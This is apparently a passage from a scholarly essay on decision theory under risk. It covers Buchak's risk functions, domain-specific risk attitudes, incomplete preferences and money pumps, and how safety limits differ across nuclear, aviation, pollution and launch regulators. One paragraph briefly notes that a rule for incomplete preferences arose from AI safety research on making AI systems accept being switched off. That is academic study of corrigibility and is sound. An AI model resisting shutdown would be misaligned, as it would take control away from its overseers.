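Thoma, in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, raises a different problem for Buchak, which is that a person with a single risk function may have little use for it. She starts with a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson, who turned down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. With r(p) = p² and a constant value for money, this makes sense. A single bet is worth

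−100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25

and so he refuses it. Two bets together are worth −$12.50 and three are worth about $9. A hundred are worth $4,004.56, not far below their average of $5,000, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out.

But nobody faces just one small gamble. The colleague probably had retirement savings in shares, and every day he chose routes to work and places to have lunch without knowing how they would turn out. Decision theorists call him resolute if he picks the best plan for the whole series of gambles and sticks to it. A resolute colleague should accept each favourable bet as part of the plan, even though he would refuse it as the only gamble of his life. Thoma concludes that, for small stakes, a resolute person who considers her whole life will behave much like someone who follows expected utility theory.

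Buchak's risk function applies to a single measure of utility, so it covers every domain at once. In one of Thoma's examples, a commuter can cycle to work and always arrive on time, or take a train that may make her late or leave her time for coffee. She also chooses between a restaurant with reliably bland food and one where the food is either great or unpleasant. If she plans two days' travel by itself, she cycles on both days. If she plans the same travel together with one lunch, she takes the train on both days and eats at the risky restaurant. Her travel choice changes only because she considered it along with lunch.

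She could keep her caution by planning one domain at a time, but the experiments with pairs of gambles showed that this can lead people to choose dominated combinations. She could also drop the requirement to be resolute. Thoma replies that either move makes the agent's behaviour depend on how she happens to divide up her decisions, so her risk function no longer describes a steady disposition. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak concedes to another critic, Rachael Briggs, that people who follow her own theory have more trouble simplifying everyday decisions, but she denies that this makes them irrational.

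Thoma's result may explain some cases where a person seems to have different attitudes to risk in different domains. Someone makes thousands of small choices about money but may face major surgery only once, so good and bad luck can even out across the financial choices but not over a single operation. She could sensibly be close to risk-neutral about her investments and very cautious about surgery while using the same risk function for both.

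Small chances of death don't average out as small bets do, because surviving ninety-nine walks can't make up for dying on the hundredth. In Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance of death counts about twice as much as in expected utility theory, and so do a hundred such chances taken together. The two theories therefore still differ for the hazards that most concern safety officials. Buchak's would halve a person's ceilings for all small fatal risks but leave the ratios between them almost unchanged.

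### What a doctor should infer

Doctors who choose for patients who can't choose for themselves sometimes need to know whether a patient's attitude to risk carries over from one domain to another. Suppose an unconscious man could have a treatment that is certain to give him eight years of life, or one with an even chance of giving him sixteen or four. If every year is worth the same to him, the second treatment is better on average, at ten years. But with the risk function r(p) = p², it is worth 4 + 0.25 × 12, or seven years, so he should have the first. His wife tells the doctor that he is a trader who cares only about his average return, which supports the second treatment only if he takes the same attitude to his health.

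If the patient must have one risk function, and his trading reveals it, the doctor should choose the second treatment. But his trading may not reveal it, since Thoma's argument implies that even a cautious person should be nearly risk-neutral across thousands of small trades. And if Stefánsson and Bradley are right, his attitude to chances of gaining money is poor evidence of his attitude to chances of survival. If either argument holds, the doctor would do better to ask what the patient has said about illness and surgery.

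The philosopher Nicholas Makins argued in 2023 that doctors should defer to patients' attitudes to risk. This is harder to apply when patients don't endorse their own attitudes. *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes*, a reply to Makins, describes patients who systematically make riskier choices than they think they should. Makins proposes that doctors defer to the attitudes such patients would endorse on reflection.

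A useful way to sort differences in risk attitude between domains is by whether the person thinks she ought to have them. A woman who is bold with money and careful with her health, and thinks she ought to be, meets her own standard. If she thinks she ought to be equally careful with both but keeps betting her savings, she fails by her own standard, whatever decision theorists conclude about risk functions. Her failure is closer to weakness of will than to a mistake in weighing chances.

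In practice a doctor can't easily find out which attitude to risk a patient would endorse. The patient may also have views about which attitudes he ought to endorse, and there is no obvious level at which to stop. Another reply, *Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023), points out that a doctor usually decides only whether to offer a treatment, because British law and the General Medical Council require doctors to share the decision with the patient. A conscious patient can then apply his own attitude to risk, so the doctor need not work out what it is.

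### How much people vary

Psychologists often measure attitudes to risk in different domains with the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, a questionnaire about financial, ethical, recreational, social, and health and safety risks. It originally had no questions about medical care. In *DOSPERT+M*, Rosman, Garcia and colleagues (2013) used an added medical section to compare attitudes to medical risks with attitudes to the other risks among a national sample of Americans.

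People's answers differ a good deal between domains, but their attitudes to risk may not. Someone who skis but won't buy shares may think skiing is safe, or expect to enjoy it more than the money he could make. The psychologists who developed the scale therefore also asked people how risky each activity seemed and what benefits they expected from it. Differences between domains came at least as much from how risky the activities seemed as from people's attitudes to perceived risk. Later work with a new version of the scale found that these attitudes also differ between domains.

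The skier may be wrong about the danger without being incoherent, and if skiing is worth more to him than a larger pension, he hasn't made any mistake.

A person may also have both a general attitude to risk and attitudes to particular risks that differ from it. Weber and her co-authors (2022) modelled the answers of 3,123 Americans this way to look for groups of people with similar combinations of the two. Treating risk attitudes as either general or specific to each domain can therefore be a mistake, since a man may be bolder than his friends in nearly everything and still be timid about his health.

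Choices between insurance policies are better evidence about coherence because the outcomes are all sums of money. Suppose a man pays $60 a year to reduce the excess on his car insurance by $500, when 8 in 100 drivers like him make a claim. He refuses to pay $30 for the same reduction on his home insurance, where 5 in 100 make a claim. He pays $7.50 for each percentage point of risk on the car but won't pay $6 on the home, though losing $500 is the same loss whether it comes from a dented car or a burst pipe. He may still be consistent if he thinks he is a worse driver than most and has a 12% chance of a claim, because he is then paying only $5 a point for the car.

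Economists studied thousands of employees of Alcoa, an aluminium company, who chose their health, drug, dental and disability insurance and how to invest their pensions. The risks were all financial, and the options within each type could be ranked by how much risk they left with the employee. People who bought more cover than their colleagues in one kind of insurance tended to buy more in the others, but their insurance choices predicted their investments much less well. The economists estimated that a single level of risk aversion could explain all their choices for at most about 30% of the employees. The rest made choices that didn't fit the economists' model, though some of them may have known things about their own health that the economists didn't.

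Paid experiments remove most of that doubt, since the experimenter sets the probabilities. Deck, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *A failed attempt to explain within subject variation in risk taking behavior*, gave people several such tasks and found that the same person's caution varied considerably from one to the next. They also surveyed the participants' attitudes to risk in different domains, but these didn't explain the variation. Some of it may be noise, or confusion about unfamiliar tasks, so we should hesitate to conclude that people have a separate attitude for every domain in which they behave differently.

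These results can't show what rationality requires. If most people violate a norm, the norm may be bad, or most people may be making the same mistake, as they do with some probability puzzles. But the results can show how often people have an excuse. The skier can appeal to the pleasure of skiing, and the patient to the special horror of gambling with her life. Such excuses are hardest to make in experiments like the one in *Domain Effects and Financial Risk Attitudes* (2010), which offered people identical gambles described in terms of seven financial matters, such as a pension, a mortgage or an insurance policy. People's choices varied with the description. Someone who takes a gamble with his pension but refuses the same gamble with his mortgage has to say what else is different. If he can't, he is in the same position as the woman who sold her lottery ticket for $300,000 and bought it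 back for $450,000.

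## What incommensurable values permit

A safety official can spend $10 million on a measure that would prevent one death on average. After careful thought, she can't say that the measure is worth the money or that it isn't. She isn't indifferent, because then any discount would settle the matter, and she is still undecided when the contractor takes $1,000 off the price.

Her reaction makes sense if preventing the death and keeping the $10 million are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Her preferences are then incomplete, because she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Incomplete preferences violate the completeness axiom of expected utility theory, but if rationality permits them, they may excuse some of the differences in what people pay for safety.

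### The small-improvement argument

The contractor's discount illustrates the small-improvement argument, which Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, traces to Ronald de Sousa and Joseph Raz. In her example, someone thinks that neither a career in corporate law nor one in philosophy would be better than the other. An extra $1,000 would improve the legal career. If the two careers had been equally good, the better-paid legal career would now be better than the one in philosophy. It doesn't seem to be, so they were not equally good.

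*Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) describes a chooser with incomplete preferences as having no settled rate for trading one consideration against another. This is different from not having thought about the trade-off. Gustafsson says in *Money-Pump Arguments* that someone has a gap in her preferences only if she would still fail to rank the options after comparing them.

One objection is that one of the careers is better, or they are exactly equal, and the chooser can't tell. Chang replies with a case where ignorance seems unlikely because the chooser has tried both options. Someone who has tasted a coffee and a tea may judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either.

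People have less authority over how careers or safety measures compare, and for these Chang offers a more abstract argument. At a low enough price, the official's measure is better than keeping the money, and at a high enough price it is worse. If a single dollar can't turn it from better to worse, there must be some price at which it is neither. It can't be exactly as good as the money at that price, because it would then be better at fifty cents less and worse at fifty cents more, and a single dollar would make the difference after all. This resembles the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, and some philosophers think it shows only that "better" is vague. Chang denies that her argument depends on vagueness.

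She also thinks that many such options are comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Mozart is more creative than a very bad sculptor, and a series of small improvements, each in one respect, would turn that sculptor into Michelangelo. If no such improvement can make two comparable artists incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument does rely on the vagueness of the phrase "is comparable with". The official needn't decide whether her options are on a par or incomparable, because neither relation determines which one she should choose.

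Her situation would be different if there were a correct price for preventing a death and she didn't know it. If she believed it was somewhere between $5 million and $15 million, with every figure equally likely, it would be natural to act on the average. She would then buy every measure that cost less than $10 million per death prevented and refuse every one that cost more. So she has some freedom in choosing a price only if there is no correct one.

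### A range of exchange rates

Suppose instead that she accepts as permissible every rate from $5 million to $15 million per expected death prevented. She prefers one option to another only if it is better at every rate in this range. She would therefore buy any measure that costs less than $5 million per expected death prevented and refuse any that costs more than $15 million. Between those prices she has no preference, and taking $1,000 off a price of $10 million would not give her one.

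One year she declines a road barrier at $12 million and buys a railway signal at $8 million, each of which would prevent one death. Any single rate between $8 million and $12 million per death prevented would explain both choices, so an observer couldn't tell that she has a range.

The next year she declines a barrier at $6 million and buys a signal at $14 million. Declining the barrier fits a rate of $6 million or less, buying the signal fits a rate of $14 million or more, and her range includes rates of both kinds. But buying the barrier instead of the signal would also have prevented one death, for $8 million less. If the deaths are equally bad and she can move money freely between the two budgets, her pair of choices is dominated.

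Two choices are often permissible individually even though making both would be a mistake. For example, a woman may promise her Saturday to her brother or to her sister, but not to both. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley discusses a puzzle about someone who can't compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari and faces a sequence of choices. He concludes that incomplete preferences can be rational over time, and that the relation between preference and permission is subtler than philosophers usually assume.

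When the official can move money between measures and buy more or less of each, she avoids waste if the highest price she pays for safety is no higher than the lowest price she refuses, because any rate between the two is then consistent with all her choices. If she pays more than a price she refused, no single rate is consistent with her choices, and she could have bought the same safety for less.

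Taking money out of the calculation wouldn't remove the difficulty. Hansson (2010), in *Cost–Benefit Analysis*, points out that there is no definite answer to how many cases of juvenile diabetes are as bad as one death. An official who had to divide doctors' time between preventing the two would also need a range, and she could waste time just as the other official wastes money.

### A money pump with a road barrier

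Gustafsson argues that the gaps themselves are irrational, because someone could use them as a money pump. His first attempt has the same structure as the official's second year. Suppose she has already planned to build the $6 million barrier and can't afford the signal as well. In spring she can cancel the barrier and keep the money, which would let her buy the $14 million signal in autumn. She has no preference between the barrier and $6 million, or between the signal and $14 million, so each step seems rationally permissible. If she takes both, she pays $8 million extra for the result the barrier would have given her.

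Nothing forces her to do both, and the exploiter may get nothing. But Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. If her preferences are rational, he says, one of the two choices must be irrational. It can't be the autumn choice, because by then the barrier is gone and only the options still open to her should matter. He concludes that she shouldn't have cancelled in spring, because cancelling could lead to a result she likes less than the barrier but not to one she likes more.

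Someone who is always this cautious can be forced to pay. Suppose that the planned barrier costs $10 million, and the official knows that the contractor will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. She pays an extra $1 million for the barrier.
2. She pays an extra $2 million for the barrier.
3. She cancels the barrier for free.
4. She cancels the barrier for a fee of $1 million.

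If she refuses all four, she gets the barrier at the original price.

Gustafsson reasons backwards from the last offer. Cancelling for a fee would save her $9 million overall, which is within her range, so she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer, to cancel for free, could therefore leave her paying to cancel, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to cancelling for free. So she would cautiously accept it. At the second offer, she would then choose between a barrier for $12 million and no barrier, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her paying $12 million for the barrier instead of $11 million, with no chance of a result she prefers to paying $11 million. So she accepts the first offer and loses $1 million.

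### Remembering what one has refused

She could refuse all four offers. Gustafsson's argument assumes that she can't rely on herself to do this, because her earlier refusals don't affect what it is rational to do at the fourth offer. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that money-pump arguments aren't theorems, since they need substantive assumptions, and disputes one of the assumptions used in the argument for completeness.

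Suppose she follows a rule of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She won't pay to cancel after refusing to cancel for free, or pay $12 million for the barrier after refusing to pay $11 million. She can therefore refuse every offer safely. In the earlier case, the rule lets her cancel the $6 million barrier in spring, but she must then refuse the $14 million signal in autumn.

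Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a rule of this kind. It comes from a debate in AI safety about whether designers could use incomplete preferences to make an AI system that lets people switch it off. John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that a system with incomplete preferences must follow a dominated strategy. Under Petersen's rule, an agent may follow any plan that is still acceptable to it, unless that plan was worse at an earlier stage than another plan that is still acceptable. Petersen proves that the agent never follows a dominated plan as long as its preferences contain no cycles like the one that trapped the professor in the first section. The proof also covers plans whose results depend on chance.

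Gustafsson considers a similar policy of sticking to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He replies that abandoning the plan would not be irrational. The official ruled out buying the signal only because the barrier was better, and in autumn she can no longer have the barrier. If she let the barrier influence her then, she would be caring about a sunk cost.

Sunk costs usually lead people astray by making them choose something they would otherwise reject, such as sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. Petersen's rule never does this. It only chooses between options that the official doesn't rank, and she has to choose between those somehow. Gustafsson may be right that rationality doesn't require her to follow the rule. But if she can follow it without ever acting against her preferences, her preferences don't force her to lose money, and the case against gaps in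 preferences is weaker than the case against cycles.

But the rule takes away much of her freedom. If she buys a measure at $8 million per death prevented and refuses one at $12 million, she can no longer refuse anything cheaper than $8 million or buy anything more expensive than $12 million. If she next buys a measure at $10 million, she can choose freely only between $10 million and $12 million. After enough decisions, she will look as if she had a single rate all along. Wentworth made this objection in a comment on Petersen's article, saying that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete.

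Petersen distinguishes what an agent does from what it was permitted to do. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and anyone watching can then predict where it will end up, but the mule never preferred hay. Likewise, the official could have started by paying $14 million and settled on a higher rate. Petersen also proves a limit on how far the rule can fill in an agent's missing preferences when unforeseen options appear. The proof assumes that if X is comparable with Y, and Y with Z, then X is comparable with Z. The official's preferences don't meet this condition, because she can rank a $4 million barrier above both a $6 million barrier and no barrier but can't rank those two against each other. So the proof doesn't rule out her range shrinking to a single figure.

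### Choosing between sealed plans

In the cases so far, the official knew what each measure would do. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers someone who has no preference between two prizes, even when one of them is slightly improved. In his puzzle, called opaque sweetening, a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds which prize, and someone then adds a small bonus to one box. Hare asks whether the person must choose the box with the bonus.

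For the official, the boxes could be sealed plans from two districts. One plan saves $10 million and the other prevents one death. The northern district adds $100,000 to whichever plan it has.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| North | saves $10.1 million | prevents one death and saves $0.1 million |
| South | prevents one death | saves $10 million |

The northern plan gives her the same chances of the same prizes, with $100,000 added to each. According to the principle of stochastic dominance, she must therefore prefer it. But if the coin landed heads, she has no preference between saving $10.1 million and preventing one death, and she has no preference if it landed tails either. So she knows before opening the plans that she won't prefer the contents of the northern one. According to a rival principle, statewise maximality, she may therefore choose the southern plan.

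*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) and *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (Bader 2017) defend the first principle. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield) defends a principle of the second kind. One argument for this principle is that the official would have no preference if she had full information, so she needn't have one now. This argument seems weak, because full information wouldn't give her any reason to choose the southern plan either, and she already has a reason to choose the northern one.

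A second pair of plans makes the southern choice look worse. Suppose the same coin decides both pairs but in opposite ways, so that heads gives the second northern plan the prevented death and tails gives it the $10 million. However the coin lands, the official prevents one death and saves $10 million if she chooses the southern plan both times, but prevents one death and saves $10.2 million if she chooses the northern plan both times. Someone who defends choosing the southern plan can again reply that each choice may be permissible even if the pair is not. But the official would then have to know how the chances in all her decisions were related, which is a lot to ask. She can avoid the loss without knowing this if she always takes the bonus.

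Averaging over prizes she can't rank has an awkward consequence, though. Suppose that her budget includes the $14 million signal but not the $6 million barrier. On heads she will add the barrier, and on tails she will cancel the signal. She doesn't prefer either result to leaving the budget alone. But at a rate of v million per death, the average value of the toss in millions is

½(v − 6) + ½(14 − v) = 4

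whatever v is, so she prefers the toss to leaving the budget alone. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes a principle that forbids this. If someone prefers one gamble to another, she must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. He proves that for incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options, this conflicts with the independence axiom. *Hard Choices Made Harder* reaches a similar result, that no decision theory for such people can satisfy every one of a handful of plausible conditions. Anyone who allows gaps in preferences therefore has to give up something plausible about risk.

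### Different prices for different hazards

The official isn't irrational for settling on $7 million per death when another official settles on $13 million, if both figures are within the permissible range. The official may also refuse the $6 million barrier and buy the $14 million signal if the law prevents her from moving money between roads and railways, because money left over in the railway budget might then be worth much less to her than money left over for roads. But if she can move money and hasn't noticed that she can, her range of rates doesn't excuse the loss.

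Some people apply different rates to a hazard depending on how it is described. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) suggests that this can be rational if preferences needn't be complete. A man with no preference between a gamble and a sure $500 might take the gamble when it concerns his pension and the $500 when it concerns his mortgage. This seems harmless if the choices are otherwise the same. But if the pension gamble he took was worse than the mortgage gamble he refused, he could have done better by taking the mortgage gamble and the $500 for his pension.

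The kinds of death may be incommensurable too. Suppose the official thinks that dying of cancer is at least as bad as dying in a crash and at most three times as bad, but can't be more precise. She may refuse to pay $6 million to prevent a crash death and pay $14 million to prevent a cancer death, even if she can move money between the two. Those choices make sense if she values preventing a crash death at $6 million and a cancer death at $15 million, because two and a half times as much is within her range. She would still need to use one price for all crash deaths and one for all cancer deaths, unless they differed in some other way that mattered to her.

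This excuse covers price differences of up to a factor of three, because her uncertainty about the comparison extends no further. In Tengs's figures, the benzene rule cost over 300 times as much per year of life saved as the workplace standard. To excuse that difference on these grounds alone, an official would have to say that she can't tell whether losing a year of life to benzene is 300 times as bad as losing one to an accident at work.

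## Why safety limits differ between industries

Safety regulators often publish the probability of harm they will allow without saying what they would pay to reduce it. These probabilities vary widely, but nobody can compare them without converting them first, because they measure different things. Britain's nuclear regulator uses 1 in 10,000 for a person's chance of dying in a year, while the US aviation regulator uses 1 in a billion for the chance of one kind of failure in an hour of flight.

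### Converting the limits

*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for a member of the public and above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for a worker. A chance below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable" for either. In the units used earlier for the commuter, the limits for the public are 100 in a million and 1 in a million.

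The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its safety goals as fractions of other risks. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* gives the 1983 version. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For the population of the wider area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year and 20 in 10,000 die of cancer, which are round figures, the goals are

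0.001 × 5/10,000 = 0.5 in a million

0.001 × 20/10,000 = 2 in a million

The aviation limit comes from FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration that manufacturers may follow but don't have to. It concerns "catastrophic failure conditions", which normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. Each should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number comes from. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours, and a typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal one. For a passenger who flies 100 hours a year, if nobody survives such an accident, the yearly risk is

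100 conditions × 1/1,000,000,000 per hour × 100 hours = 10 in a million

A pilot who flies 900 hours a year would face a risk of 90 in a million. Both figures leave out part of the risk of flying. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by crew or maintenance staff, and it covers some mechanical failures, such as an engine throwing out broken parts, under other rules.

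For cancer caused by air pollutants, the EPA generally treats a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 as the highest acceptable for the person most exposed to a plant's emissions, and tries to keep as many people as possible below 1 in a million. Spread over a 70-year lifetime, these limits are 1.4 in a million and 0.014 in a million a year. These are risks of getting cancer, so the risks of dying from it are lower. They are also cautious estimates. According to Open University teaching material, a one-in-a-million figure of this kind is an upper bound, and the true risk could be zero.

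For commercial space launches, *Safety Requirements*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, limits the chance of a casualty to 1 in a million per launch for any member of the public. Someone who lives near a site with 50 launches a year could therefore face a yearly risk of up to 50 in a million, if every launch exposed her to the full limit. A casualty may be a serious injury, so we can't calculate her chance of dying without knowing what share of casualties are fatal.

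| Limit | Published figure | One person's yearly risk, per million | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear sites, death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year | 100 and 1 | None |
| US reactors, sudden death | 0.1% of other accident risk | 0.5 | 5 accidental deaths per 10,000 people a year |
| US reactors, fatal cancer | 0.1% of other cancer risk | 2 | 20 cancer deaths per 10,000 people a year |
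| US aircraft systems, death of a passenger | 1 in a billion per flight hour for each failure condition | 10 | 100 conditions, 100 hours in the air, no survivors |
| US air pollutants, cancer | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a lifetime | 1.4 and 0.014 | 70 years of exposure |
| US space launches, casualty | 1 in a million per launch | 50 | 50 launches a year, all at the limit |

Some of the difference between industries' safety limits comes from the period each limit covers. Aviation's limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic failure applies to each flight hour, and it is no longer the strictest limit when converted to a yearly risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) both use the figures one in 10,000 and one in a million, but the EPA's limits are 70 times stricter because they cover a 70-year lifetime, while ONR's cover a single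 year.

Some limits don't by themselves determine any one person's risk. A launch operator must also keep the expected number of casualties among the whole public to 0.0001 per launch. If 100,000 people are in range, their average risk is one in a billion, but the rule doesn't fix how many people are in range or how the risk is spread among them. In 1982 the NRC also proposed that a large-scale core melt should have a probability below 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. This looks like ONR's limit, but a core melt may kill nobody if the containment building holds. A neighbour's chance of death also depends on how often containment fails, which way the wind blows and how far away she lives.

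### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even when those risks are already below 1 in 10,000. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes three tests. Regulators ask whether a risk is so great that they must refuse it, or so small that no further precaution is necessary. If it is neither, the company must reduce it as far as is practicable, taking into account the benefits of the activity and the cost of reducing the risk further. HSE calls risks in this middle range tolerable rather than acceptable, because people put up with them for some benefit and expect someone to keep trying to reduce them.

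The commuter's chemical plant, at 20 in a million a year, would fall in the middle range. Suppose that 1,000 neighbours each face this risk, and that a filter would halve it for 20 years. The filter would prevent

1,000 × 10/1,000,000 × 20 = 0.2 deaths

on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the filter is worth £400,000. The plant should install it if it costs £300,000 and may refuse if it costs £20 million. If it costs £600,000, the plant should probably still install it, because British courts have held since a 1949 case about a coal mine that a company may refuse a precaution only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

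Gross disproportion is compatible with paying the same price to prevent each death. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million and inspectors always insist on precautions that cost up to three times their benefit, they are in effect using a price of £6 million. But if they insist on ten times at reactors and only twice at chemical plants, the prices are £20 million and £4 million, and they could be wasting lives as the official with the trains and buses did.

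ONR's upper limit isn't absolute either. ONR may let an old site operate above it for a time if the operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and has a plan to do so later. Below 1 in a million, inspectors stop asking for improvements because their time is better spent elsewhere, although the legal duty remains.

According to the NRC history, the 1982 draft of the American goals called for the risk to society to be "as low as reasonably achievable", but the 1983 version dropped the phrase. Under that version, staff were to do no further cost-benefit analysis once a plant had met all the design objectives, whereas in the British system the comparison of costs and benefits begins once the risk is below the upper limit.

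British and American safety standards may be much closer than their best-known figures suggest. The British level comparable to the American goals is 1 in a million, the point at which inspectors stop asking for further safety improvements. That is between the American goals of 0.5 and 2 in a million. British regulators look 200 times more tolerant if their upper limit of 100 in a million is compared with the American goal of 0.5 for sudden deaths.

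### Differences a regulator could defend

As in the example of the trains and buses, a regulator who will spend the same amount to prevent each death will allow more risk where safety costs more. She will also allow more risk where fewer people are exposed, because the same safety measure prevents fewer deaths. If the chemical plant had 100,000 neighbours instead of 1,000, the filter would prevent 20 deaths and be worth £40 million, so she should require it even if it cost £20 million. Each neighbour would then face a risk of 10 in a million, compared with 20 in a million for the smaller group, which would have no filter.

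The launch rules have a rough version of this built in. If 100 people each face the individual limit of 1 in a million, the expected number of casualties is already 0.0001, the most the rules allow. With 10,000 people in range, the average risk must fall to 1 in 100 million. (Some regulators also demand lower probabilities for accidents that could kill many people at once, which raises a different question and is left to the next section.)

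The value of making an aircraft design safer depends partly on how many aircraft are built. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, will fly 90 million hours. At the FAA's limit of one in a billion per hour, a single failure condition would cause 0.09 accidents on average over the life of the fleet. This fits the FAA's aim that no such condition be expected to occur on any aircraft of a given type, although a hundred conditions at the limit would cause nine accidents. If each aircraft carries 150 people and preventing a death is worth $10 million, removing one condition is worth up to $135 million. For a fleet of ten aircraft, it is worth up to $1.35 million. A regulator could defend a stricter limit for the larger fleet, but the FAA applies the same limit to both.

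Limits can also differ because industries have different benefits and alternatives. In 1980 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, and preferably fewer than two. If the nuclear limit is based on a comparison with coal, it should tighten when a cleaner source of power replaces coal as the alternative.

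The committee also suggested spending up to $1 million to prevent a delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to prevent an early death. Counting the years of life lost could justify this difference if an early death takes about five times as many years as a delayed one, for example 40 instead of eight.

ONR has a reason to allow workers ten times as much risk as the public, because workers are paid. At the commuter's rate of $10 for each one-in-a-million chance of death, a worker at the 1 in 1,000 limit would want $10,000 a year, which an employer could add to her wages. A neighbour at the 1 in 10,000 limit would want $1,000 a year, and it is less clear how she would get it. HSE notes that people insist that other people's activities add very little "extra" risk, and that they dread some hazards, including radiation, more than others. A regulator can give weight to consent or dread, subject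 to the same-feature test.

### Accidents of history

Many of the limits are based on risks that people already faced. Risktec, a consultancy, reports that HSE adopted a limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers because it was close to the risk that groups in dangerous jobs faced. HSE's table of everyday risks puts high-risk groups in industries such as mining at that level. If mines had been safer, the limit for nuclear workers might well have been lower, even though reactors would have been no easier to make safer. This is Starr's method of inferring a norm from past behaviour, and it has the same weakness, since the miners' risk may have been too high.

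The NRC ties its goals more directly to other risks. If twice as many Americans died in falls and car crashes, the goal for sudden deaths would rise from 0.5 to 1 in a million, even though the costs and benefits of reactor safety had not changed. The only apparent advantage for a regulator is the convenience of telling the public that a reactor adds only a thousandth to their existing risk.

Other differences come from what regulators choose to count. Under the launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the limit of 1 in a million per launch applied to each hazard separately, so one person could have faced a combined risk of 3 in a million from debris, toxic gas and blast. The current limit covers all three combined. NRC (1998) describes a similar mismatch, in which the agency's safety goals measured effects on society within 10 miles of a reactor but its cost-benefit guidelines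 used 50 miles. Using the larger radius may raise the calculated number of deaths, but it doesn't make the reactor more dangerous.

Limits set per launch also don't cap the yearly total, so if launches become ten times as frequent, the public may face ten times the yearly risk without any operator breaking a limit. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommended the same limits for orbital and suborbital launches, although a weather satellite and a short tourist flight may bring very different benefits. A simple rule helps regulators avoid arguments about what each flight is worth, which is a reasonable excuse for some imprecision, but it doesn't show that the two flights deserve the same limit.

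The 70-fold gap between ONR and EPA is harder to explain by costs or benefits. Both use 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but ONR applies them per year and EPA per lifetime. This suggests that round numbers had more influence than any calculation of what a year or a lifetime of safety is worth. The gap doesn't show that either agency is inconsistent, since they answer to different governments. OECD-NEA (2011) found that differences even among nuclear regulators are hard to resolve because their safety goals rest on different principles and assumptions.

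Britain has gone furthest towards a common standard. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended HSE's nuclear framework to other industries, and reports that nobody HSE consulted identified an area where the proposed limits would cause difficulties. A single ceiling can't be right for every activity, but it does little damage in Britain as long as companies meet their duty to compare the costs and benefits of reducing risk below it. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticizes the way industry uses the limits. A company that treats 1 in 10,000 as a target may stop reducing risk while cheap improvements are still available.

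Laws can also limit when an agency may weigh cost against safety. A US appeals court ruled in 1987 that EPA must decide what level of a hazardous air pollutant is safe without considering cost, and may consider cost only when deciding how much further to reduce it. An EPA official who follows this rule may have to require a very expensive filter while an official at another agency rejects a cheap road barrier, even though neither has incoherent preferences. Congress could remove the difference by changing the law. If Congress wants to keep the difference, it should be able to explain why preventing a cancer caused by air pollution is worth so much more than preventing a road crash.

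## Risks that could kill everyone at once

A limit on each neighbour's chance of death treats a leak that might kill one of them the same as a leak that might kill the whole town. Many people want to be stricter about the second. Catastrophe aversion means preferring many small accidents to one large accident with the same expected number of deaths. If that preference is reasonable, the limit on the probability of a disaster that could kill everyone should be even lower than a limit based only on expected deaths.

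### Fairness and catastrophe aversion

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that catastrophe aversion conflicts with a preference for spreading risk fairly. Suppose an official can choose one of two workers to die, toss a separate coin to decide whether each worker lives, or toss a single coin to decide whether both live or both die. Each option results in one death on average.

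Let one death have a badness of 1 and two deaths a badness of d. Naming a victim has a badness of 1. Separate coins give a 1/2 chance of one death and a 1/4 chance of two, so their average badness is 1/2 + d/4. If the official thinks it fairer to share the danger than to name a victim, then

1/2 + d/4 < 1

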